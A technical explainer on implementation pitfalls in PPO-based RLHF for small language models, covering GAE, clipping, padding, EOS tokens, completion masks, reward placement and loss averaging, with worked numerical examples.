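# Implementation pitfalls in PPO-based RLHF for small language models

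## How the PPO training loop for a small language model works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks that people can judge but cannot reduce to a formula, such as writing a good summary of a forum post. The model in training, or policy, writes completions to a set of prompts. A reward model gives each finished completion a single score that estimates how a person would judge it. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy's weights to make tokens that turned out better than expected more probable and those that turned out worse less probable. The early RLHF work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, and students who write RLHF from scratch usually start with it too.

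*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) divides the full pipeline into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model learns to imitate human-written examples. The second trains a reward model on pairs of completions, using a person's choice of one completion from each pair. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen completion and $y_r$ the rejected one, training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, so the loss falls as the chosen completion's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The third step is the PPO loop. A student exercise normally skips the first two steps and starts PPO with a pretrained model and a ready-made scoring function.

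Mistakes in this loop seldom stop the program. In *Lecture 4*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert ranks silent implementation mistakes, such as a wrong mask, a stale stored value or a mismatched shape, as the hardest bugs, harder than errors in the mathematics. The loop handles about ten arrays of nearly the same size, and code that multiplies the wrong two still returns a number.

### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

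In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and collects rewards until the episode ends. A common first example is CartPole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole. The state is four numbers, the action is a push to the left or right, and each step that the pole stays upright earns a reward of 1. arena-in-12-weeks' *PPO and RLHF*, a guided version of the ARENA curriculum for AI safety engineers, applies these terms to text generation. The agent is the language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and one completion is one episode. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible actions at each step, compared with CartPole's two. The environment is trivial because the next state is the old one with the new token appended.

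Text also differs from CartPole in that the reward comes only once, after the last token. A completion of 24 tokens gets one score, and the algorithm has to divide the credit among the 24 choices. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a whole-completion view that avoids this problem by treating the entire text as a single action and giving every token the same credit. PPO normally takes the token-level view, training a value head, a small layer on the language model that predicts at each token the reward still to come. It then credits each token according to how the prediction changed after it.

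In RLHF, the discount factor $\gamma$ is almost always 1, whereas other areas of reinforcement learning use it to make distant rewards count for less. The score applies to the completion as a whole, and Lambert argues that a lower $\gamma$ would give early tokens less credit for no principled reason.

### The objective

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote down the reward that most later code still follows. The policy should maximize

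$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts, $y$ is a completion sampled from the policy $\pi_\theta$, $\theta$ is the policy's weights, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own samples, equals the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

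Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's choices varied and its completions within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the penalty also helped define the task, because labelers judged only whether a text was positive or vividly descriptive, and the penalty alone had to keep it coherent and on topic.

### One iteration, step by step

At the start of each iteration, the program draws $B$ prompts and the policy completes each one. The policy's weights at this point define the "old" policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward model or toy function then scores each completed text.

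The policy and the reference model then process the same token sequences again to compute the probability of each sampled token. For a batch of $B$ sequences of length $L$, a language model returns raw scores (logits) of shape $(B, L, \text{vocabulary})$. The logits at position $t$ predict the token at $t+1$, so the code drops the last position, aligns the rest with the tokens from the second onward, applies a log-softmax and selects the entry for each token that occurred. The result is an array of log-probabilities of shape $(B, L-1)$. The value head produces one prediction per position in the same pass.

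Next the program builds a reward for every token. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the KL penalty splits up token by token, and the score goes to the last one:

$$r_t = -\beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\right) + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & t = T \\ 0 & t < T \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the position of the completion's last token. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's first RLHF code, has an example with real GPT-2 numbers. The prompt is "usually" and the completion is the three tokens ", he would". On the first rollout the policy and the reference model are identical, so all three penalties are zero. After some training the log-probabilities might differ from the reference model's by −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With $\beta = 0.15$ and a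 score of 0.4, the rewards come to 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. (The post prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would pay the policy for drifting. The objective needs the minus.)

From these rewards the program computes advantages, which measure how much better each token turned out than the value head had predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) works backward from the last token:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma \lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

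$V(s_t)$ is the value head's prediction just before token $t$, and both $V$ and $\hat{A}$ are zero beyond the end of the completion. The prediction error $\delta_t$ is the reward received at one step plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction. The decay parameter $\lambda$ controls how much later errors count toward the advantages of earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is its own $\delta_t$, which gives steady estimates that inherit every error of the value head. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the whole remaining reward minus the prediction, which avoids that bias but is very noisy. $\lambda$ is usually set to 0.95.

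Suppose the value head predicted 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 for the three tokens above. The last token's surprise is 0.305 − 0.25 = 0.055, which is also its advantage. The middle token's surprise is 0.006 + 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.056, and adding 0.95 × 0.055 from the last token gives an advantage of 0.108. The first token's advantage is 0.253. Adding each advantage to the corresponding prediction gives 0.353, 0.308 and 0.305, which are the targets $\hat{G}_t$ for training the value head. Most implementations then whiten the advantages, rescaling them across the batch to zero mean and unit variance.

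Only now does the program change any weights. For every completion token it computes the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

in practice as the exponential of a difference of log-probabilities, and from it the clipped policy loss:

$$L^{\text{policy}}_t = -\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

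The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, usually 0.8 and 1.2. arena-in-12-weeks tabulates a few values of the clipped objective before it is negated to give the loss. For an advantage of +1, ratios of 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 yield 0.5, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2. Once a good token has become 20 percent more likely, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. For an advantage of −1, ratios of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5 yield −0.8, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.5. Making a bad token less likely stops improving the objective once the ratio reaches 0.8, but if the token has become more likely, the full gradient remains and pushes its probability back down. So clipping removes the gradient only where the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

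The value head has a loss of its own, the squared distance to the target. Common implementations clip this as well:

$$L^{\text{value}}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\left[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{G}_t)^2,\; \left(\text{clip}(V_\phi(s_t), V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \varepsilon_v, V_{\text{old}}(s_t) + \varepsilon_v) - \hat{G}_t\right)^2\right]$$

where $V_\phi$ is the current prediction, $\phi$ the weights behind it, $V_{\text{old}}$ the prediction at rollout and $\varepsilon_v$ the clipping range. The program adds the two losses as $L^{\text{policy}}_t + c\,L^{\text{value}}_t$ and averages over completion tokens only. Lambert gives 0.5 to 1.0 as a typical range for the weight $c$; Huang and colleagues used 0.1.

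### Epochs and minibatches

Generating text is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each rollout batch before discarding it. One pass over the stored batch is an epoch. Within an epoch, the program may shuffle the batch and split it into minibatches, taking one optimizer step for each. If a minibatch is too big for the GPU, the program can split it into microbatches and add up their gradients before taking the step. Hugging Face gives an example in which a batch of eight completions is split into two minibatches of four, each made of two microbatches of two. Four epochs over this batch take sixteen forward passes and eight optimizer steps.

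Clipping can only take effect if the policy takes more than one gradient step per rollout. On the first step, the policy still equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so every ratio is exactly 1 and the gradient is the same as that of the unclipped loss. With one epoch and one minibatch there is no second step, so PPO reduces to an ordinary policy gradient with GAE advantages. With two minibatches, the ratios start to change in the middle of the first epoch.

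Ziegler and colleagues ran four epochs per batch, with one minibatch per epoch. Their style runs used 2 million completions in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 rollouts and 7,800 optimizer steps. The 2024 summarization runs used 1 million completions in batches of 512, which gives the same totals.

### What the rollout stores

Much of the bookkeeping involves tracking which values the program computes once and which it recomputes at every step. In the table, $B$ is the number of completions in the rollout and $L$ is the padded length of prompt plus completion.

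| Stored at rollout, then fixed | Shape | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | $(B, L)$ | input to every forward pass |
| Completion mask | $(B, L)$ | picks the tokens that count in the loss |
| Log-probabilities under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | $(B, L-1)$ | denominator of the probability ratio |
| Log-probabilities under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $(B, L-1)$ | KL penalty |
| Old values | $(B, L-1)$ after alignment | GAE and value clipping |
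| Scores | $(B,)$ | final-token reward |
| Per-token rewards, advantages, value targets | $(B, L-1)$ each | GAE and the two losses |

Each optimizer step recomputes only the log-probabilities under the current policy and the current value predictions. No gradient may flow through anything in the table. A small demonstration in arena-in-12-weeks runs six updates on a toy agent and asserts after each one that the old log-probabilities, old values, advantages and returns have not changed. If the program accidentally refreshes the old log-probabilities along with the new ones, the ratio stays at 1 and the program does not crash.

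In OpenAI's style tasks, $L$ was 88, with 64 prompt tokens and 24 completion tokens. In the summarization reproduction, it was 565, with 512 prompt tokens and 53 completion tokens. The full logits are far too large to keep. With GPT-2's vocabulary, 1,024 sequences of 88 tokens would produce about 4.5 billion logits, which would take up 18 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Keeping only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens would require about 90,000 numbers.

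Memory also affects the choice of model. Full PPO needs a policy, a value model, a reference model and a reward model. Lambert estimates that the weights of four 7-billion-parameter models take up roughly 56 gigabytes, before counting gradients or optimizer states. A small exercise avoids most of this memory use by attaching the value head to the policy.

### The classroom version

Small-scale PPO experiments usually train GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, or a model such as the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open language models. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* documents the best-known variant. GPT-2 receives the first few words of a movie review and completes it, and a classifier sets the reward by rating how positive the result sounds. Each step generates and scores 256 reviews, and the whole run takes about two hours on one graphics card.

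An even simpler reward counts full stops. arena-in-12-weeks assigns it as the first complete RLHF run, before any sentiment reward. The function fits on one line and has no noise, and anyone can tell from the samples whether training worked, since a policy trained only on this reward will fill the page with punctuation. But because the function accepts any string, the exercise can miss bugs such as misplaced padding or text without a proper ending. These may make a trained reward model return nonsense, while the count of full stops will still look reasonable.

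Ziegler and colleagues used a toy reward to compare PPO with a known optimum. They trained a small classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log-odds that a text was positive as the true reward, with no humans involved. For a known reward, the best possible policy has a closed form, $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so they could estimate by sampling the reward a perfect optimizer would get at each level of KL divergence. They then compared the PPO runs of the 124-million-parameter model with that curve.

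PPO is less dominant than it was. Since reasoning models arrived, many teams have turned to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several completions for each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so it needs neither a value head nor GAE. GRPO keeps the probability ratio, clipping, completion mask and (optionally) reference model, so a student who has implemented these correctly in PPO can reuse them.

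### Where the known details come from

Much of what appears in RLHF implementation checklists comes from a codebase that Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI wrote to show that reinforcement learning from human preferences could work on natural language. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on two stylistic continuation tasks and two summarization datasets. For style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough for people to prefer the tuned model to the original 86 percent of the time. They released their code, but the public version works only with the 124-million-parameter model and runs on TensorFlow 1, which is long out of date.

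In a 2023 Hugging Face post, Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra set out to rebuild OpenAI's original code in a modern framework and match its learning curves. They first had to run the original for comparison, which they managed only on a machine with eight 32-gigabyte V100 GPUs. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost, so they substituted similar datasets. Their curves closely match the originals on the style tasks. They did not attempt the summarization tasks, where a single run of the original took nearly four days and training was brittle. Huang, Liu and von Werra (2024) presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR as *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, with implementations in PyTorch and JAX.

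Matching curves are good evidence that the list of details is sufficient to reproduce OpenAI's behavior, but much weaker evidence of which details are necessary. A detail can be on the list because training fails without it, or because someone at OpenAI happened to write the code that way in 2019.

The 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues, which describes 25 implementation details, was much larger and had a different target: OpenAI's 2020 follow-up work, in which a model learned to summarize Reddit posts. Huang and colleagues tested whether bigger models would again write better summaries. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds, on machines with eight H100 GPUs. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for one at each stage. Bigger models did write better summaries. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose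 the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written references nearly 80 percent of the time, though it also tended to choose longer summaries. The smallest model, which is closest to a student's set-up, was the least reliable. Two of its runs reached a higher total reward than the others, but the judge chose their summaries less than 20 percent of the time.

### How much of PPO lies in its details

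*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gave reason to take such lists seriously before either reproduction appeared. It compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), on simulated walking robots. People had generally credited PPO's advantage to clipping. Engstrom and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's standard PPO code contained nine other changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out: value clipping, reward scaling, a particular weight initialization, a decaying learning rate, reward clipping, observation normalization, observation clipping, tanh activations and a cap on the gradient's size.

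To separate the two explanations, they then built the missing combinations, PPO without the extras and TRPO with them. Each entry in the table is the mean final reward of at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the extras | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extras | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the extras | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
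| TRPO without the extras | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |
| PPO with extras, no clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |

TRPO with the extras beat PPO without them on all three tasks. On Hopper, the extras added 17 percent to PPO's reward and 21 percent to TRPO's, while switching between the algorithms made almost no difference. PPO without clipping did about as well as the full version on Humanoid, and on every task it had a higher average than the version with clipping but no extras. That comparison somewhat favors the version without clipping, because it was the only PPO variant whose search also covered which extras to use. Engstrom and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that, with the extras held fixed, the choice of algorithm has no significant effect. On Humanoid, TRPO with the extras leads PPO with the extras by 224 points, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

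The paper also tests four of the nine changes in all sixteen on-off combinations, each with five seeds and its own best learning rate. Reward scaling, initialization and learning-rate decay each made a clear difference, but value clipping, which most RLHF code still includes, did not. The largest probability ratios in the policy updates regularly exceeded the clipping limit. This can happen because clipping the loss removes the incentive to move further but cannot shorten a step that has already overshot.

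How far this applies to language models is uncertain. The robots' networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and started from random weights. Pretraining has already fixed a language model's initialization and activations, and its observations are tokens, which aren't normalized. RLHF also adds a KL penalty, and Lambert argues that this second restraint makes PPO's own limit on step size matter far less than it does for agents that learn from scratch. The RLHF reproductions contain no experiment like the sixteen-way one. In 2024, Huang and colleagues switched only reward whitening on and off, and the 2023 post compared two versions of the Adam optimizer and reported one informal test of temperature scaling.

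## Padding, masks and end-of-sequence tokens

A graphics card processes a batch of texts as one rectangular array, so every row needs the same number of tokens. Prompts vary in length, and so do completions when the policy can stop early. Programs fill the shorter rows with padding tokens, which carry no text and which every later computation must ignore. An attention mask, which is 1 on real tokens and 0 on padding, keeps the model from using the padding as context.

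GPT-2 has no padding token because it was pretrained without padding. Huang and colleagues explain in the 2023 post that models of this type train on packed text, in which documents are joined end to end with an EOS token between them, then cut into chunks of the maximum length. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* reference page lists 50256 as the EOS token ID and leaves the padding ID unset, so anyone who wants to batch prompts has to choose a padding token.

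Adding a new padding token is cleaner, but its ID can fall outside the model's embedding table. The EOS token has the last ID in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the new token gets ID 50257, one row past the end of the table. OpenAI's 2019 code also padded with an ID outside the vocabulary. The 2023 reproduction replaces every padding ID with 0 just before the forward pass and relies on the attention mask to exclude those positions. It makes the replacement on a copy, because the program still needs the original IDs to find the padding. In Pythia's vocabulary, ID 0 is the EOS token, so a program that searched the altered copy for the end of a completion would find an EOS in every padded position.

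### Reusing EOS as padding

Most people use the quicker `tokenizer.pad_token = tokenizer.eos_token`. An older PPO quickstart in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* included this line for GPT-2, which helps explain why it is so common.

Using the same token ID for padding and EOS causes a problem in supervised fine-tuning. Training code normally excludes padding from the loss by masking every token with the padding ID. If EOS shares that ID, the code also masks the real EOS at the end of each example, so the model gets no gradient for predicting it. In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often fails to stop when generating summaries. They used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end with EOS.

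Using the EOS token for padding distorts how a model learns to produce EOS, because fine-tuning masks real EOS tokens along with the padding. A common defense of this shortcut is that a model with no padding token never saw padding in pretraining, so the shortcut can't make it unlearn anything. A user in the forum thread *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?* accepts this but replies that the masking still happens in fine-tuning, which the defense doesn't cover.

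Starting PPO from a pretrained GPT-2 avoids this version of the problem, but the same confusion returns if the PPO code builds its masks by comparing each token with the padding ID. The completion's EOS then counts as padding, so the policy gets no gradient for generating it.

Padding and EOS can safely share a token ID only if the code tells them apart by position, treating the first EOS after the prompt as a real token and everything after it as padding. PyTorch's `torchtune.rlhf.truncate_sequence_at_first_stop_token` does this. With 2 as a stop token and 0 as the fill value, it turns 13, 2, 20 into 13, 2, 0, and 2, 2, 2 into 2, 0, 0. It also returns a mask that is true for the tokens it removed, which is the opposite of a completion mask, so code that uses it in the loss has to invert it first.

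A model that never stops generating may simply lack an EOS ID in its generation settings. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* describes models with this fault, whose completions end only at the length limit. Printing `model.generation_config.eos_token_id` shows whether the ID is missing, and is worth doing before retraining.

### Padding side and position indices

Prompts need padding on the left for generation, because the program takes the next token from the logits in the last column. If a short prompt had its padding on the right, that column would hold padding, and the model would continue from the padding instead of from the prompt.

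Training on finished text has no such constraint. Huang and colleagues padded on the right when they trained their reward models, in batches 638 tokens wide, but padded to the left of the prompt in PPO. The reward model's inputs in PPO therefore had a different layout from its training data, with padding before the prompt and often after the completion as well.

GPT-2 is sensitive to which side the padding is on because it uses absolute positions, with a separate learned vector added to the token at each of 1,024 positions. Right padding leaves the real tokens at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is why Hugging Face advises it for GPT-2. Left padding shifts them to later positions. *Batch generation with GPT2*, a forum post by the programmer who added that feature to Hugging Face's library, explains the fix. For a row with two padding tokens followed by `a`, `b` and `c`, the old code numbered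 the columns 0 to 4, so `a` was at position 2 instead of 0. The library's `generate` function now computes the right positions from the attention mask, provided the caller passes the mask.

PPO code also runs its own forward passes, outside `generate`, to get log-probabilities and values. There the program has to compute the positions itself. The position of column $j$ is the number of real tokens before it:

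$$p_j = \sum_{i<j} a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the attention mask. The 2023 post illustrates this with the same prompt, "usually", and completion, ", he would", as its KL penalty. OpenAI's code pads the prompt to three tokens on the right and then appends the completion, so the padding ends up in the middle of the row. The attention mask is 1 0 0 1 1 1 and the positions are 0 1 1 1 2 3. The reproduction pads on the left, which gives a mask of 0 0 1 1 1 1 and positions of 0 0 0 1 2 3. In both versions the four real tokens are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, and their logits agree. The first logit at "usually", for example, is −35.287 in both.

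OpenAI's layout puts padding between "usually" and the comma. The logits in each column predict the token in the next column, so the comma's prediction comes from a padding column. OpenAI's code corrects this by filling the padding columns with the logits from "usually". Left padding doesn't need this extra step because "usually" is already next to the comma.

Wrong positions don't show up in the usual curves. The current policy, the old policy and the reference model all use the same wrong positions, so the probability ratio still starts at 1 and the KL divergence at 0. But the log-probabilities come from a slightly different distribution from the one that produced the tokens, and the difference grows with the amount of padding. To test for this, a student can compute the log-probabilities of a short text once alone and once in a batch with a much longer text. The two results should match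 up to rounding. If the exercise uses GPT-2, the test must too, because Pythia encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, so a constant shift barely affects it.

The reward model needs the same check. A 2024 script by Shengyi Huang (vwxyzjn on GitHub) scores the same summaries with right padding, with left-padded prompts and in a smaller batch, then prints the scores side by side. For the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, Huang and colleagues found that scores differed by about 0.0005 on average between the two padding sides. They considered this negligible, but a gap of a few tenths would point to a bug.

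It is also possible to correct the positions twice. When Huang and colleagues passed position indices to `generate`, which already computes them, generation collapsed.

### The completion mask

The completion mask marks the tokens that the policy chose. Let $P$ be the padded prompt length, with columns numbered from 0, and let $e$ be the column of the first EOS at or after column $P$. If the completion has no EOS, $e$ is the last column. Then

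$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & P \le j \le e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table extends the example above. In this version, the policy ends the completion with EOS, and the completion needs one padding token on the right because another completion in the batch is longer.

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | PAD | PAD | usually | , | he | would | EOS | PAD |
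| Attention mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Position index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Completion mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Completion mask if EOS doubles as padding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attention mask and the completion mask differ only on the prompt tokens, and code that mistakenly passes the attention mask to the loss will run without raising an error.

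By this definition, EOS counts. Lambert calls mishandled stop tokens a common silent error, but accepts either convention as long as the code applies it consistently. There are good reasons to include EOS, though. Stopping is one of the policy's choices, and the loss can reinforce that choice directly only if it includes the EOS token. The reward model's score is also normally assigned to this token. And if the policy stops immediately, a mask without EOS is all zeros, so dividing by the number of tokens gives NaN. Lambert prevents this by never letting the denominator fall below 1.

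The mask must also line up with the log-probabilities, which have one column fewer than the tokens. The log-probability of the token in column $j$ is at index $j-1$, so the program should drop the mask's first column. If it drops the last column instead, the shapes still match, but in the table's example the loss would omit the comma and include the padding in column 7.

### Prompt and padding tokens in the loss

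The prompt takes up 73 percent of the columns in OpenAI's style tasks and 91 percent in the summarization reproduction. Without a mask, the loss is therefore computed mostly on text that the policy did not generate.

The harm from leaving prompt tokens in the policy loss depends on their advantages. If the code sets these to zero but averages the loss over every column, the loss is smaller, by a factor of 3.7 in the style tasks. The Adam optimizer rescales its steps, so a constant factor largely cancels. Running GAE across the whole row does more harm. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the prediction error at the end of a 24-token completion reaches the last prompt token at $0.95^{24}$, or 29 percent of its size. The update then makes the prompt more probable if the completion scored well and less probable if it scored badly. This gradient is useless because the policy can't change its prompts, but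 it also changes the completions, since the policy uses the same weights to predict both.

Padding on the right causes similar trouble. A 10-token completion in a 53-token window leaves 43 columns of padding. If the program has replaced the padding IDs with 0, which is the exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary, an unmasked policy loss raises or lowers the probability of exclamation marks after the end of the text. If the padding is EOS, the loss trains the policy to follow one EOS with another, which has little effect on the visible text but accounts for most of the gradient.

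Including padding in the value loss can make the value head appear to improve when its predictions on real tokens haven't. Padding earns no reward, so the value head soon learns to predict roughly zero there, and the small errors there lower the average. In the 10-token example, the reported loss could be about a fifth of the loss on real tokens. Unmasked padding also distorts the mean and variance used for whitening.

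A quick way to catch all of these errors is to replace the stored log-probabilities, advantages and value targets outside the completion mask with arbitrary finite numbers and recompute the loss. If the loss changes, values outside the mask are affecting it.

### Reading the score from the reward model

A reward model built on a language model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss normally applies to only one of them. For Huang and colleagues this was the EOS token. The other outputs have no defined meaning, and in their models they were almost always negative. One summary written by the 1-billion-parameter policy ends with "leave me alone?" and an EOS token. The reward model's outputs for those last tokens were:

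| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The correct score, at the EOS token, is 0.65. Huang and colleagues' code finds it by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one. If EOS doubles as padding, the first "padding" token is the EOS itself, so the code steps back to the question mark and reads 0.24. Another off-by-one error would give −1.83. All three are plausible scores, and PPO will maximize whichever one it receives. If the score comes from the wrong token, the policy learns to raise an output that human comparisons never constrained.

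PPO should read the reward at the same token the reward model was trained on. Hugging Face's GPT-2 classifier uses the last token that isn't padding. If padding and EOS share an ID, that is the token before EOS, and a reward model trained and used this way is at least consistent. A mismatch arises when a student downloads a reward model trained with a different rule. Even the two reproductions disagree about OpenAI's 2020 code, which reads the position before EOS according to the 2023 post but the EOS itself according to the 2024 paper.

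Stepping back one column from the first padding token also fails with left padding. In a row that begins with padding, the first padding token is in column 0, so the step back gives −1, which in Python means the last column. The program would then read the last column for every prompt shorter than the maximum. Huang's script avoids this by starting the search after the prompt. If it finds no padding there, it correctly uses the last column. According to its documentation, Hugging Face's classifier also falls back to the last column if the model's configuration has no padding ID. Setting a padding token on the tokenizer does not by itself set it in the model's configuration.

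An exercise that decodes each completion and passes the text to a separate sentiment classifier avoids all of this, because the classifier tokenizes the text itself.

### Placing the score in the reward array

The program must add the score to the reward of the completion's last real token. Lambert lists writing it to the last column, `[:, -1]`, as a common silent bug.

If the value head predicts zero on padding, GAE shrinks a score in the last column by 5 percent for each column it is carried back. In a 53-token window, the EOS token of a 10-token completion is 43 columns from the end, so it receives 11 percent of the score (0.95⁴³), compared with 86 percent for a 50-token completion. When scores are mostly positive, the policy therefore learns to write longer completions. When they are mostly negative, the bug favors shorter ones. Masking the rewards before running GAE would delete the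 score altogether, except in rows that fill the whole window.

This bug is easy to miss in a classroom run. If every completion has exactly 24 tokens, the last column holds each one's last real token. The bug appears only when the student adds EOS handling.

Lambert's code finds the right column by taking a running sum of the completion mask and picking the first position where the sum reaches its maximum. For the mask 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0, the running sum is 0 0 0 1 2 3 4 4, and the first 4 is in column 6 (counting from 0), which holds the EOS. The *get_rewards_ppo* function in PyTorch's torchtune library has a separate, optional argument for the index of the last valid token in each row, so a caller with padded completions has to remember to supply it.

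### Completions that never end

If the policy reaches the length limit without producing EOS, the reward model has no valid output to read. Huang and colleagues describe a remedy they call the EOS trick: such completions get a fixed score of −1. They inferred it from OpenAI's 2020 summarization model, whose summaries always ended with EOS and stayed under 48 tokens. They suspect that OpenAI sampled 48 tokens every time, replaced everything after the first EOS with padding, and gave −1 to any completion that had none. (Sampling past EOS raises problems of its own, which belong with the generation settings.)

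In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a similar rule, with a full stop in place of EOS. Their code cut each completion at the first full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and gave a score of −1 to any completion without one in that range. They called this a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, meant to make the texts easier for people to judge. The code normalized the reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the pretrained model's completions, so −1 was one standard deviation below the mean reward for those completions.

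The right constant depends on that scale. Huang and colleagues show two properly terminated summaries from their supervised 1-billion-parameter model that score −3.4 and −4.0 under the largest reward model. A policy trained against scores like these would get a higher reward by never finishing and receiving the −1. The 1-billion-parameter policies were trained against a smaller reward model, whose scale may differ. Before using the trick, it is worth checking that nearly all finished completions in a batch from the starting model score above the constant.

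The current version of the EOS trick in Hugging Face's PPO Trainer subtracts a penalty from an unfinished text's score instead of replacing the score. A text can no longer avoid a bad score by being left unfinished, but the penalty is subtracted from a score that the reward model never learned to produce. The penalty and the setting that cuts completions at EOS are both off by default. Hugging Face's own 1-billion-parameter run used both, with a penalty of 1. GPT-4o mini, the judge, preferred its summaries 64.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for the supervised model. There was no matching run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. The trainer also logs the number of EOS tokens, which should rise if the trick is working.

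The trick limits length, since a text avoids the penalty only if it finishes within the window, but it doesn't favor shorter texts within that limit. Huang and colleagues' PPO models still wrote longer summaries than their supervised models.

The EOS version is probably a bad fit for a student who starts from plain GPT-2. GPT-2 learned EOS as the boundary between web documents, so it will seldom produce one within 24 tokens. Almost every completion would score −1, leaving the policy very little to learn from. The 2019 rule is more practical because GPT-2 often writes full stops. The exercise needs neither rule if the reward is defined for any string, as a count of full stops is.

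### Averaging the loss over tokens

After masking, the program has one loss per completion token and must reduce them to a single number. Lambert compares three ways. Let $\ell_{i,t}$ be the loss on token $t$ of completion $i$, $n_i$ the number of tokens in that completion, $B$ the number of completions and $L_{\max}$ the maximum completion length:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad L_{\text{tok}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad L_{\text{fix}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{1}{L_{\max}}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

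Lambert's example has two completions. The short one has five tokens with losses of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10. The long one has ten tokens, nine with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 10. With $L_{\max} = 10$, the results are:

| Averaging | Batch loss | Weight of each token, short completion | Weight of each token, long completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per sequence | (2.8 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
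| Per token | 33 / 15 = 2.20 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Fixed length | (1.4 + 1.9) / 2 = 1.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

(The lecture gives weights twice as large for per-sequence and fixed-length averaging, because it leaves out the division by the two completions. The table includes it.)

When a batch contains two completions and one is twice as long as the other, per-sequence averaging gives each completion half of the total weight, so a token in the short one counts twice as much as a token in the long one. Per-token and fixed-length averaging weight all tokens equally, which gives the long completion twice the influence of the short one. Per-token averaging divides by the number of tokens in the batch, while fixed-length averaging divides by a constant and therefore produces a smaller update when the completions are short.

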